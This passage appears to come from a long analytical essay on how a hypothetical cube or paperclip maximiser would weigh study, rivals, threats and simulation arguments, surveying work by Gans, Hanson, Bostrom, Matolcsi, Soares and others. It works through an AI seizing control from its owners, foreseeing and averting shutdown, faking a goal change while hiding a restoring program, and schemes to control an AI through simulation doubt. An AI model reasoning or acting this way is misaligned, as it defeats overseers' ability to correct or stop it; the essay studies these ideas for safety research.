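The rule can also make the machine turn down information it would later value. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in ten billion to a flaw that would wreck every probe, and the rule treats that as zero. An inspection that uses few resources has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a warning sign, which would raise the probability of the flaw to one in ten million, high enough for the machine to redesign the probes. The machine won't spend even a trivial amount of resources on the inspection, though after a warning it would regard the inspection as essential. London and Mohseni list consistency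 between earlier plans and later choices among Good's conditions. The rule violates that condition here, and the machine studies too little instead of too much.

The ceiling on utility seems the sounder of the two remedies, because the machine remains an expected-utility maximiser and Good's theorem still holds. Ignoring small probabilities keeps the original goal but gives up the theory that made the machine's behaviour predictable.

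### Always one more year

A ceiling on utility doesn't settle when to act. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can take a reward once, at any step it likes. If it takes the reward at step *t*, it receives

1 − 1/*t*

and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. At step 10 it would get 0.9, at step 100 it would get 0.99, and waiting for one more step is always better. No policy is best, because for each one that acts, another acts a step later and does better. Yet an agent that follows this reasoning at every step never acts, and receives nothing.

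Delaying forever is a clear case of over-investment. Each delay improves the result if the agent eventually acts, but never acting is worse than acting at any step after the first.

The same thing would happen to the cube maximiser if λ were zero and study never stopped helping. It eventually acts because galaxies keep moving out of reach. If waiting until year *t* multiplies the reward by 1 − λ*t*, the best time to act is year 1/√λ, or about year 71,000 with the earlier value of λ. The pressure to act is weaker for matter that the machine has already collected, because that matter won't move out of reach. A machine that owns a galaxy could keep improving its design for the perfect cube, losing almost nothing each year, and never make one, but this delay wouldn't help the people who used to live there.

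Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which here means that two histories must have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. The waiting game doesn't meet this condition. An agent that waits a million steps before acting has the same history for those steps as one that waits forever, but the first gets a utility of almost 1 and the second gets 0.

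Discounting makes this function continuous. If each step reduces the reward by 1%, the agent does best by acting at step 10 or 11, for a reward of about 0.81. But discounting also changes the machine's goals and can make it more dangerous in the short run. The alternative is to accept a policy that is close enough to the best. Acting at step 1,000 gives up at most a thousandth of the possible reward. A designer could tell the machine to act at that step, though its utility function gives no reason to prefer 1,000 to 2,000.

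### Deciding how long to think

The stopping rule assumes that the machine already knows p(*t*), the probability that it will succeed after *t* years of study. To estimate p(*t*), it has to study how useful further study would be, which also takes time. It could then try to work out how long to spend on that estimate, and so on without end.

Stopping near the best time is almost as good as stopping exactly at it, so a rough answer will usually do. The machine whose probability of failure halves every 1,000 years, for example, loses about one part in ten million of its expected cubes if it stops 1,000 years too soon. It would lose as much to the shrinking of the universe in about 440 years, so it shouldn't spend longer than that on avoiding the error.

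This calculation relies on a smooth and known learning curve, which a machine doesn't have when it is searching for dangers it hasn't thought of yet. Finding nothing for a thousand years might mean that there is nothing to find or that the machine has been looking in the wrong place, and two copies of the machine could reasonably disagree about which is more likely. A budget fixed in advance would end the regress, but the machine will sometimes stop just before an important discovery or continue long after the last one.

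The machine might also spend time on working out what its goal means. London and Mohseni extend the value of information to this kind of reflection. In their example, an arborist and a baker seem to be in direct conflict over a rare orange until each thinks harder about what it is for, and the arborist turns out to want the seeds and the baker the rind. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent expects to gain by refining its values in this way before it acts. One condition is that the agent thinks a closer look might reveal a difference in value between two versions of the same option. A machine with an exact definition of a cube has no such doubts, but one that picked up its goal in training and isn't sure whether a hollow shell counts might gain a good deal. The time it spent thinking would still have to be subtracted from that gain.

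### Information as a goal in itself

The discussion above assumes that the agent wants information as a means of getting cubes. The knowledge-seeking agent that ignored the delusion box wants information for its own sake, so by its own standard it can never study too much.

A cube maximiser could have a little of this mixed in. Suppose its utility is

U = *N* + *w* × *I*

where *N* is the number of cubes, *I* is the amount of information it has gained and *w* is the value it places on each unit of information. If a kilogram of matter yields either 1,000 cubes or 10 units of information, the machine prefers cubes when *w* is below 100 and information when *w* is above 100. Because both terms are linear, it doesn't split its matter between them. At 99 it fills space with cubes, and at 101 it fills space with instruments. From the designers' point of view, the second machine spends far too much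 on research, but it would find no mistake in its own accounts.

Real discoveries might become harder to make as the machine learned more, and it would go back to making cubes once a kilogram yielded too little information. That depends on how it measures information. If it scores only surprise, random noise will always be surprising, and the machine could cover planets with detectors that record static. The designers could cap the reward for information, and the machine would return to making cubes when it reached the cap. They could also reward exploration only during training, but removing the reward afterwards would be too late if the machine had already learned to value information for its own sake.

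## Predicting rivals and threats

Unlike the dust between galaxies, other agents may notice the cube maximiser studying them and hide, arm themselves or make demands. The machine still has good reason to predict them, because they could end its project. It has to consider the people who can switch it off, other AIs on Earth, the successors it builds and any alien civilisations with probes of their own. Some of these may make threats, meaning promises to do harm unless the machine complies. Others are only rivals, who want the same matter but make no demands.

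The first threat to the machine is its owners, because they can already stop it. In the earlier example, a new machine that cooperated for ten years had a 45% chance of seizing control, after allowing for a 10% risk that its owners would shut it down. If it could always foresee the shutdown a month ahead, it would make its desperate attempt, which has a 2% chance of success, and its overall chance would rise only to 45.2%. If it could foresee the shutdown a year ahead, talk its owners out of it half the time and make the desperate attempt otherwise, its chance would be 47.6%. The earlier warning raises its chance by 13 times as much because the machine still has time to influence the decision.

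A competing AI in another laboratory would weaken the case for waiting, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the competitor were 50% likely to seize control within the ten years, waiting would still give the machine a 22.5% chance of success. Acting at once would be better only if the competitor were more than about 96% likely to seize control first.

### Why an AI might not build a stronger one

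The machine could also try to improve its chances by building a more powerful AI to help it. The economist Gans (2018) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a paperclip AI might decline to do this, because it would have the same trouble controlling its creation that people have controlling it.

His model is an economy without property rights, which economists call a jungle. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. The AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain any. If f(*s*) is what people of strength *s* own and c(*y*) is the cost of reaching strength *y*, the AI chooses the *y* that maximises

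∫₀^*y* f(*s*) d*s* − c(*y*)

Suppose people own 10 units in total, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. If reaching strength *y* uses 10*y*² units, the AI stops at 0.5. It uses 2.5 units to take 5, and leaves the stronger half of the population alone. If reaching strength *y* uses only 4*y*² units, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses, so the AI continues to 1 and takes everything.

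Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by activating specialist AIs with their own goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would seize whatever it could to become more powerful, including everything the paperclip AI owned. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never activates the specialist. It does activate AIs that specialise in research, since they have no power to take anything from it, and they don't build a power-seeker because it would take their resources too. The paperclip AI therefore has to trade for its steel, and people are no worse off because of it.

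Gans argues that it would not work for the paperclip AI to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seized. The specialist would have to switch itself off when it had finished, and it could never be certain that nobody needed it any more. It would keep gathering power as a precaution, much as the AI with a million paperclips keeps recounting them.

The result holds only if the paperclip AI is almost sure that the specialist would betray it. If trade would bring it a million paperclips and a loyal specialist would bring it a trillion, an expected-utility maximiser activates the specialist if it puts the chance of loyalty above one in a million. A stronger copy of itself would be even less of a threat to a cube maximiser, because it counts cubes no matter who makes them. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal.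 Keeping its goal is one of the things such an agent would work hardest at, so the model is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests.

### Changing a goal to earn trust

The agent in Omohundro's example adds a desire for retribution to its goals so that attackers will believe its threats. A young paperclip AI could also change its goals to make its promises to its programmers believable. Suppose the programmers can read its utility function, and that it would make 1,000 units of paperclips if they let it run. If it cares only about paperclips, there is a 5% chance they let it run, so it expects to make 50 units. If it rewrites itself to devote half its resources to human welfare, the chance rises to 80% and it expects to make 0.8 × 500 = 400 units, which makes the rewrite eight times better by its original goal.

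A promise to share wouldn't work as well, because a machine strong enough to ignore its programmers would have no reason to keep the promise. After the rewrite, sharing is part of the machine's own goal. Pretending to have changed would serve the old goal better still, so the programmers would look for a hidden program that restores it. The altered AI should look for one too, because it now cares about people and its earlier self had a motive to plant such a program and erase the memory of doing so.

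A series of goal changes can end badly for the original goal even if each change seems reasonable at the time. Suppose a cube maximiser and a sphere maximiser merge and give each shape half the weight in their new utility function. They then meet a stronger AI whose goal is to make spheres and eliminate cubes, and it offers to help them if they adopt that goal. With its help they could make so many more spheres that, by their merged goal, the gain outweighs the loss of every cube. They accept, and the former cube maximiser starts destroying cubes. It could have prevented this by ruling out, at the time of the merger, any later change that was bad by its original goal. But other agents would have less reason to trust a machine with that rule.

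If many equally strong AIs were competing to survive, each might have to give more and more weight to being a good ally, until little remained of its original goal. But a machine that quickly became stronger than everyone else would have no one to reassure, so it would keep its goal.

### How many rivals are out there

Whether the machine will ever meet an equal depends partly on when and where other advanced life appears. The best-known estimate, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. It assumes that life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than its planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million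 times the chance. Since most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today.

They explain this by a deadline. Some civilisations are "grabby", meaning they expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent newcomers from arising there. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have arrived before grabby civilisations filled the space around them.

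The model needs three numbers. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in the Earth's history, giving a middle estimate of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as typical of when they start. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see none of these civilisations. We would see slow expanders as huge patches in the sky long before they reached us. Fast ones would give us almost no warning, and would already have reached most of the places from which we could have seen them. An empty sky therefore suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

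By this estimate, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. The model also gives the time between the start of one civilisation's expansion and its first meeting with another:

| Share of civilisations that have met a neighbour | Half light speed, *n* = 6 | Three-quarters light speed, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
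| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

Each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord counts in the reachable universe.

Rivals would also increase the loss from delay. Suppose they are closing in from every side and would meet the machine's probes in a billion years. Each year the machine waits, they advance by another year's travel, and it loses about one part in 670 million of its final volume, some eight times the loss from the expansion of space. Spending a million years on study to gain a tenth of a percentage point seemed worthwhile earlier, but the machine would now lose more than it gained.

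The weak point in the grabby aliens argument is its reliance on the hard-steps model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that the origin of humans, or something like them, was more predictable than that model implies. If so, we may not be early, and grabby aliens would not be needed to explain why we are. That would remove an argument for rivals, but it would not show that there are none.

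Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) avoids the dispute by using a simpler model with only a launch rate, a speed and a starting date. If probes travelling at a tenth of light speed had first set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, more than about one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies would be enough. We could be in one of the last empty regions, but *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the cosmological principle, which holds that no part of the universe is special. If we are not in such a region, launches must have been extremely rare. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might expand without any visible sign, in which case we can infer less from an empty sky about how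 many there are. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this, and accept that they could then no longer estimate the speed.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes the case that there are no other civilisations to meet. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each of several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. The paper uses a toy example to show how this can mislead. The example has nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance that the galaxy is empty. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

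Real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. When they include it, they find a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the fact that we have seen no one else raises this to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations are used. The 85% figure relies on nobody having settled our part of space. In Hanson's model this is weak evidence, since a civilisation like ours could only arise in an unsettled region. A figure nearer the middle of the range therefore seems safer.

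An agent with linear utility should generally plan as if it were alone and arm itself when it sees a rival coming. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to having all 20 billion galaxies to itself and a 50% chance to being confined by rivals to 30 million. The crowded case supplies only 0.15% of the cubes it expects to make. If it set aside 1% of its matter for weapons in advance, it would lose the equivalent of 200 million galaxies in the empty case, more than six times all it could hold in the crowded one. The exceptions are rivals so fast that it would see them too late, and neighbours weak enough for it to conquer.

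### Simulating young civilisations

A machine could predict what kind of rivals to expect by studying how they come into being. The forum post *Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) proposes that a paperclip maximiser would simulate a vast number of young civilisations and record which superintelligence each one built. It makes sense to start with evolved creatures because there are far fewer kinds of them than of possible superintelligence. The results would help the maximiser decide how much of its resources to put into its military and what other AIs might want to trade. It would run more simulations of civilisations that arose early, because those have had time to take the most space. It would stop each run before the new superintelligence became powerful, since even a simulated one could be dangerous. Miller and Turchin also argue that we are probably in one of these simulations.

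They also list reasons why they might be wrong. The maximiser may expect never to meet anyone, or it may need fewer resources to estimate the range of rivals directly. A commenter similarly observes that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule. A rough model of how societies develop AI might be enough, and it might contain no conscious beings. Others reply that a detailed simulation could also need few resources if it reproduced only the brains of the people who make the important decisions.

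Another objection is that superintelligences may be predictable without simulation. If game theory leads them all to behave the same way, their origins hardly matter. One commenter compares the project to studying single-celled organisms to learn about human psychology, and would rather build weapons and study advanced game theory. The objection is persuasive about how rivals would fight or bargain, but less so about what they want, because a cube maximiser and a guardian of living planets could use identical tactics and still make very different trading partners.

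Even if simulation is the best method, the machine may not need many runs. With a thousand, it could estimate the share of civilisations that produce an aggressive AI to within about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000, to within about 0.3. More precision is worth the extra computation only if it would change what the machine builds. Extra runs also would not correct a mistake common to all of them, such as a wrong theory of how life begins. The machine could save more computation by concentrating on moments when a small change would alter the outcome, as another commenter suggested. Similarly, a poker analyst spends few trial runs on hands that the player always folds.

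### When prediction makes a threat worthwhile

Learning about rivals can leave the machine worse off if some of them make threats. Suppose the machine has 100 units of matter and a rival demands 20. The rival has bound itself to attack if the machine refuses. The attack would destroy half of the machine's matter and cost the rival 5. In each cell below, the machine's result comes first and the rival's gain or loss second:

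| | Rival makes no threat | Rival threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's policy is to pay | 100, 0 | 80, 20 |
| Machine's policy is to refuse | 100, 0 | 50, −5 |

Once the rival has made the threat, handing over 20 units leaves the machine with 80, while refusing leaves it with 50. But the rival gains 20 by threatening a machine that gives in and loses 5 by threatening one that refuses, so it does better to leave the machine alone if it expects refusal. A machine known to refuse therefore keeps all 100 units, 20 more than one known to give in.

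The threat can work only if the machine knows about it. Normally the rival would send a message, but a message from a distant galaxy might take billions of years to arrive. If the machine models the rival in enough detail, it can work out the threat without a message. A rival that predicts this has a reason to commit to the attack, which it wouldn't have if the machine never modelled it. Distance doesn't protect a cube maximiser, because its goal covers cubes everywhere and the rival can threaten to destroy some in the rival's own region.

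A machine that always refuses does worse if some rivals threaten it regardless, perhaps because they can't read its policy. If these make up a share *q* of all rivals, the machine can expect to end up with 100 − 50*q*. Giving in would leave it with 80, so refusing is better as long as *q* is below 40%.

The policy also shouldn't apply to a rival that would attack anyway. If the rival would gain 10 units by attacking instead of losing 5, refusal won't deter it, and the machine does better to give up 20 units to save 50. So before refusing, the machine should work out whether the rival would still attack if it expected to receive nothing. That requires modelling the rival, so the machine loses the protection that ignorance of the rival gave it.

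### Racing to commit and racing to arm

Two machines that understand the value of a firm policy may each try to adopt one first. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of matter. If neither has committed to a demand, they split the units equally. If only one has committed to taking 80, the other settles for 20. If both have committed to taking 80, they fight and are left with 10 each.

Whoever commits first gets 80 units, provided that the other finds out in time. A machine that stops to study its rival may discover that the rival has already committed, in which case the best it can do is accept 20. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before they look, which is called a commitment race. If neither can see what the other has done, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with 75% probability. They then fight 56% of the time and expect 27.5 units each, when a simple agreement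 would have given them 50 each.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the rival's behaviour depends on whether it expects the machine to look. The machine could make a more careful commitment, for example to split equally with anyone who would do the same and to fight anyone who demands more. That removes the incentive to demand 80 from it. But two machines could still fight if they disagree about what counts as an equal split, perhaps because one includes dark matter and the other doesn't.

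Spending on weapons leads to a similar loss. Suppose each machine's share of the 100 units equals its share of the total spent on arms, so that if it spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, it ends up with

100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

If the rival puts 25 units into weapons, the machine does best to match it, and vice versa. Each gets half the matter and has 25 units left after subtracting what it used on weapons. If both had used 1 unit, they would have divided the matter in the same way and kept 49 each. With ten machines in the contest, weapons would use up 90% of the matter.

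Resources spent on forecasting the other side have the same effect when they only help one machine outguess the other. Neither machine is spending too much by its own standards, because it would be worse off if it cut back alone. Both could gain from a treaty with inspections or from merging their goals, as the makers of cubes and spheres did. Miller and Turchin suggest that superintelligences able to infer each other's values might avoid some of these conflicts before they meet.

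### Whether an AI should think about aliens at all

In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky advises designers to keep their first advanced AI from thinking about aliens. He means a limited AI that carries out tasks for people, and he knows of no such task that requires modeling a distant superintelligence.

Yudkowsky sees four dangers. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence closely enough is running one inside itself, and it might break out. The AI might come to believe that it is itself in a simulation and act to please whoever runs it. It might give in to blackmail by something it has only imagined, such as a paperclip maximiser that will do something terrible unless the AI adopts its goal and hides the change from its programmers. The simulated aliens might also be conscious, and the AI could harm them during its research. Yudkowsky admits that a ban on such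 modelling would be hard to build, because any sufficiently advanced AI would naturally consider aliens when it wondered why the sky looks empty, and would also have practical reasons to consider them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that he was not worried about the simulated superintelligence. He argued that it would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens was the best way to build a powerful AI, and in that case we would already have failed for other reasons. He also expected any AI with that much computing power to think about its own thinking. It would then need to judge its own weaknesses accurately, a problem designers have to solve anyway. Finally, he objected on tactical grounds that if AI safety researchers raise worries that sound crazy and prove unfounded, other researchers will stop listening to their valid ones.

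Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of an AI that had enormous computing power but used only a fraction of its abilities because of how its designers had set its preferences. A hostile mind simulated inside it would be smaller but without that restraint. He agreed that this was not a problem to raise with people who already found the subject hard to take seriously.

This answer seems right for an AI of that kind, since Christiano's argument about slow development doesn't rule one out. It is unclear how likely anyone is to build such an AI and then let it think hard about aliens. Christiano's comment also doesn't address the blackmail problem. Blackmail requires only that the AI predicts a threat and is disposed to give in to it, even if nothing breaks out.

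A ban on asking about aliens would not hinder an AI that designs furnaces. But a cube maximiser would have a reason to find a way around the ban, because it could no longer forecast who might take most of its galaxies.

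## How a simulation could mislead the agent

A machine that models distant civilisations may consider whether one of them is modelling it. Miller and Turchin imagined a maximiser that runs simulations to forecast its rivals, but simulators could also try to change what an AI does by running many copies of its situation and rewarding the copies that behave as they wish. If the cube maximiser can't tell whether it is a copy, and the simulators offer enough cubes, it has a reason to obey them even if nobody is simulating it.

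### Why copies create doubt

Self-locating uncertainty means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, illustrates it with Dr. Evil, a villain on the moon who plans to destroy the Earth. Philosophers who never mislead anyone write to tell him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Both Dr. Evil and the duplicate remember growing up as a young villain. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original.

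The argument that Al should think himself exactly as likely to be the original as the copy uses a coin toss. Researchers copy a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the copying. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%. That should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al. Elga argues that it should also be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the copy. These three probabilities are all 10% only if "tails and Al" and "tails and copy" have a probability of 45% each, and the two heads cases 5% each. Al should therefore give a probability of 50% to being Al and 50% to being the copy.

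Someone who thinks Al may trust his memories will count them as evidence for heads, and so will reject the claim about learning "heads and Al, or tails and copy". Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more generally that such principles treat uncertainty as risk and tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. A machine seems to have less reason than Al to trust its memories on this point, since anyone with its files can copy them.

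Elga limits his principle to situations within a single possible world. Without that limit, you would have to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person reading a page.

### Promises to an AI that doesn't exist yet

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested using this kind of doubt to restrain a dangerous AI. As Turchin (2021) recounts in *Message to Any Future AI*, Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI, he would have it copy the rogue AI that might have arisen instead and run the copy in a simulation. If the copy destroyed the simulated humanity, he would switch the copy off. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

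Nelson also promised, more vaguely, to ask the friendly AI afterwards which promise would have worked best, and then keep that one. He limited what he would give up to about one hundred-thousandth of the resources people would have by then. To be worth making, a promise had to raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same proportion, for example by cutting the chance of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

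Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways the plan could fail. People might not bother to run the simulations, or the AI might ignore anything it regarded as coercion. Nelson also observes that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that other powerful minds might not either. One item applies directly to the cube maximiser. If utility is linear in resources and even a small change in behaviour means giving up a substantial minimum amount of them, people may be unable to offer enough in return.

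Bostrom discussed a similar idea in *Superintelligence* called anthropic capture, in which an AI thinks it may be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. The EA Forum classes this as a capability control method, which restricts what an AI does without changing what it wants. A cube maximiser controlled this way still wants only cubes and cooperates because it expects to be rewarded with them.

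### Trading with cookies

The simulators need not be in contact with the AI, or even in the same part of the universe. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes such trade as a last resort for designers who can't specify human values in time. They would build an AI whose goal requires something only distant AIs can supply, and hope that some of those AIs care about people.

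Bostrom calls the thing it wants a cookie. It might be a particular one-megabyte file, and the AI would want as many alien AIs as possible to make one. An alien AI that works this out can make the file in return for influence over what our AI does. If U₁ is the AI's main goal, perhaps a botched one such as paperclips, and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, its utility is roughly

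U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where γ sets how much cookies matter. Suppose the AI controls 10^11 galaxies, γ is 0.1 and no alien would otherwise make a cookie. Persuading 1% of them to do so multiplies its utility by 1.001, so it would give up about 10^8 galaxies for this. (Bostrom gives 10^9, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Suppose also that the aliens capture only 1% of that gain, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. People would still get about 100 galaxies.

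The recipe has to be one that a superintelligence can guess but a civilisation like ours can't. A file of the human genome would be a poor choice, even though only aliens descended from something very like us would know it. In a sparsely populated universe, nobody else would have our genome. In a crowded one, there would be AIs that wanted almost every possible genome, so any alien could make one at random and expect to trade it. Alien AIs might also copy themselves to gain influence, which is why Bostrom would count only those that arose independently. If enough other AIs want the same cookies, ours may get them without giving anything in return.

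Distant AIs wouldn't need to offer a cube maximiser cookies, since they could make cubes for it. But this would take far more of their resources, because they couldn't use the material in the cubes for anything else. Bostrom also acknowledges that a botched AI might value only the paperclips it makes itself, in which case there would be nothing to trade.

### One planet against ten

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a scheme in which people reward the AI directly. In a future where people have built an AI that shares their values and have spread through much of the universe, they would use a small part of their resources to simulate societies on the verge of building advanced AI. In each simulation, they would wait until an AI with some other goal takes over, and then see what it does.

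To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

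A real AI that complies loses only the Earth and can still take the rest of the universe. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being simulated. With linear utility it complies when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. If compliance costs *C* planets in reality, the reward is *R* planets, and the AI thinks the simulators will pay with probability *q*, it complies when

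*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qR*)

| Case | Cost if real | Reward if simulated | Chance of payment | Complies if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 1 planet | 10 planets | 100% | 9.1% |
| AI half trusts the promise | 1 planet | 10 planets | 50% | 16.7% |
| AI mostly distrusts the promise | 1 planet | 10 planets | 10% | 50% |
| Compliance is costlier | 10 planets | 10 planets | 100% | 50% |
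| Compliance causes a year's delay | 3 galaxies | 10 planets | 100% | almost 100% |

The delay is the most serious of these changes. The quickest way to start launching probes might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and Ord's figure for the loss from waiting is three galaxies a year, far more than ten planets. Matolcsi replies that the AI will probably need the time to think anyway, and could build its industry on Mars. If it still objects, people could offer more. He estimates that even with rival civilisations closing in, a year's delay would lose at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. Offering the AI one ten-millionth, or about 2,000 galaxies by Ord's count, would therefore restore the ratio of ten to one.

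People would have a stronger bargaining position with an AI that has a bounded goal, because such an AI gains almost nothing from extra planets. Matolcsi would ask it to hand power to a successor that shares human values but protects the old AI and its project. In the simulation, an AI that did so would be certain to reach its goal. One that merely spared people would have a 50% chance, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25% chance. Suppose handing over power adds one percentage point to the AI's risk of failure in the real world. The AI would then prefer handing over power to merely sparing people if it thought there was at least a 2% chance that it was in a simulation.

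The scheme offers much less protection during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the number of planets given to the AI in proportion to the number of people killed, but a real AI could gain the whole universe by winning. If a massacre improved its chances by even one percentage point, the lost planets would hardly matter. He therefore still wants to use ordinary means to prevent a takeover.

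### Can the simulators deliver?

Matolcsi was partly answering Soares, who had argued that people can't get good treatment from an AI by making it doubt whether it is in the real world. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI could easily recognise simulations built by people today, as current systems often recognise tests. The real world has far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and its history explains how the AI came to exist. If the AI made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day, which would be very hard to fake without simulating an enormous number of minds.

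This argument is convincing if the builders are present-day engineers, but it doesn't apply to Matolcsi's plan, in which the builders control galaxies and the AI is young. If computer simulations weren't good enough, the builders could let life evolve on a real planet under a fake night sky. An AI can't rule out a simulation based on how much computing power it sees if it doesn't know how much exists outside the simulation.

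Soares also argued that people can't get more from the AI than they can give in return. Suppose they ask it for a tenth of the galaxies and promise to use them to simulate and reward it. Even if they give back every galaxy they received, the AI is no better off than if it had kept them. Matolcsi agrees, but in his proposal the rewards come from worlds where people succeeded without the AI's help. The proposal therefore works only if the AI gives those worlds enough weight, and Soares disputes that it would.

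On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every quantum event splits the world into branches, so people might succeed in some branches and fail in others. But a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that people succeed in 20% of the branches. Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi may give it a 10% chance of being 7, but it is 7 either in every branch or in none. Soares suspects that our success or failure is also nearly settled already. If success required 75 even-odds coincidences, the surviving branches would have 1/2^75 of the weight of the others, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. The reachable universe has roughly that many stars, so even if the survivors gave up everything they had in exchange, they could barely secure one star for people in the other branches.

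Matolcsi thinks this is far too pessimistic. The survivors could belong to branches that separated from ours decades or even centuries ago, as long as their civilisation resembled ours enough to make the same promise. Many accidents can happen in even a few years, such as a war that halts chip production or an illness that keeps an important researcher from working. He also argues that if such accidents couldn't change the outcome, it would be hard to explain why anyone's work on AI safety was worthwhile.

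Soares replies that more distant relatives have many more doomed civilisations to rescue. But he accepts that 75 lucky events starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, because chance affects who is born. He says he chose 75 as the point at which nobody could offer a star, not as an estimate of our prospects, so the figure leaves a wide range of possibilities open. If the surviving branches had a billionth of the weight of the doomed ones, they could offer each doomed branch the equivalent of at most 20 galaxies. That would easily make up for the loss of a planet, but not for a delay that lost 200 galaxies.

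The survivors also don't know which AI won in the other branches. It might want paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Suppose 1,000 goals are equally common, and the survivors divide the resources they offer equally among them. AIs with any given goal then receive a thousandth of the resources, but they also control only a thousandth of the lost worlds, so the terms of the trade are unchanged. If the survivors instead spread the same resources over a million goals, of which only 1,000 ever occur, each real AI can expect only a thousandth as much. The trade therefore requires the survivors to guess the goals fairly accurately, but not to identify one particular AI.

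### Why would they reward kindness?

Even if powerful simulators exist, they may not care what happens to people. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement that an AI could equally imagine an alien who would be upset if it let people live. Matolcsi expects the most obvious simulators to be humanity's descendants, since they have a special interest in simulating Earth at this moment. An AI that had taken over could share this interest, and might want its copies to do something quite different.

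Turchin argues that the possibilities don't cancel out, because killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. That is a good reason for the AI to wait, but not to promise never to harm people. Matolcsi's test requires the AI to give up the option of harming people, which is the flexibility Turchin says it should value.

People who reach a safe future might also decide not to keep Matolcsi's promise. They would have to give up ten planets that they could fill with happy lives to save one planet elsewhere, which is a bad trade for anyone who values all lives equally. In the comments on his post, one reader compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answers that a rich adult might well honour a vow to spend one part in a hundred million. Another commenter points out that the young AI won't know whether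 people will keep the promise either, and suggests that the AI would put the chance at a half. The threshold would then still be only 16.7%.

### Changing who the programmers are

Simulators might not need to offer an AI anything if its goal refers to whatever is causing its inputs. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes this danger. Suppose the designers tell their machine to make whatever shape its programmers really want, and define the programmers as the people who cause the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence runs 999 copies of the machine and supplies their keystrokes itself. If the machine considers itself equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, it concludes with 99.9% confidence that its programmer is the superintelligence, and makes whatever shape the superintelligence wants.

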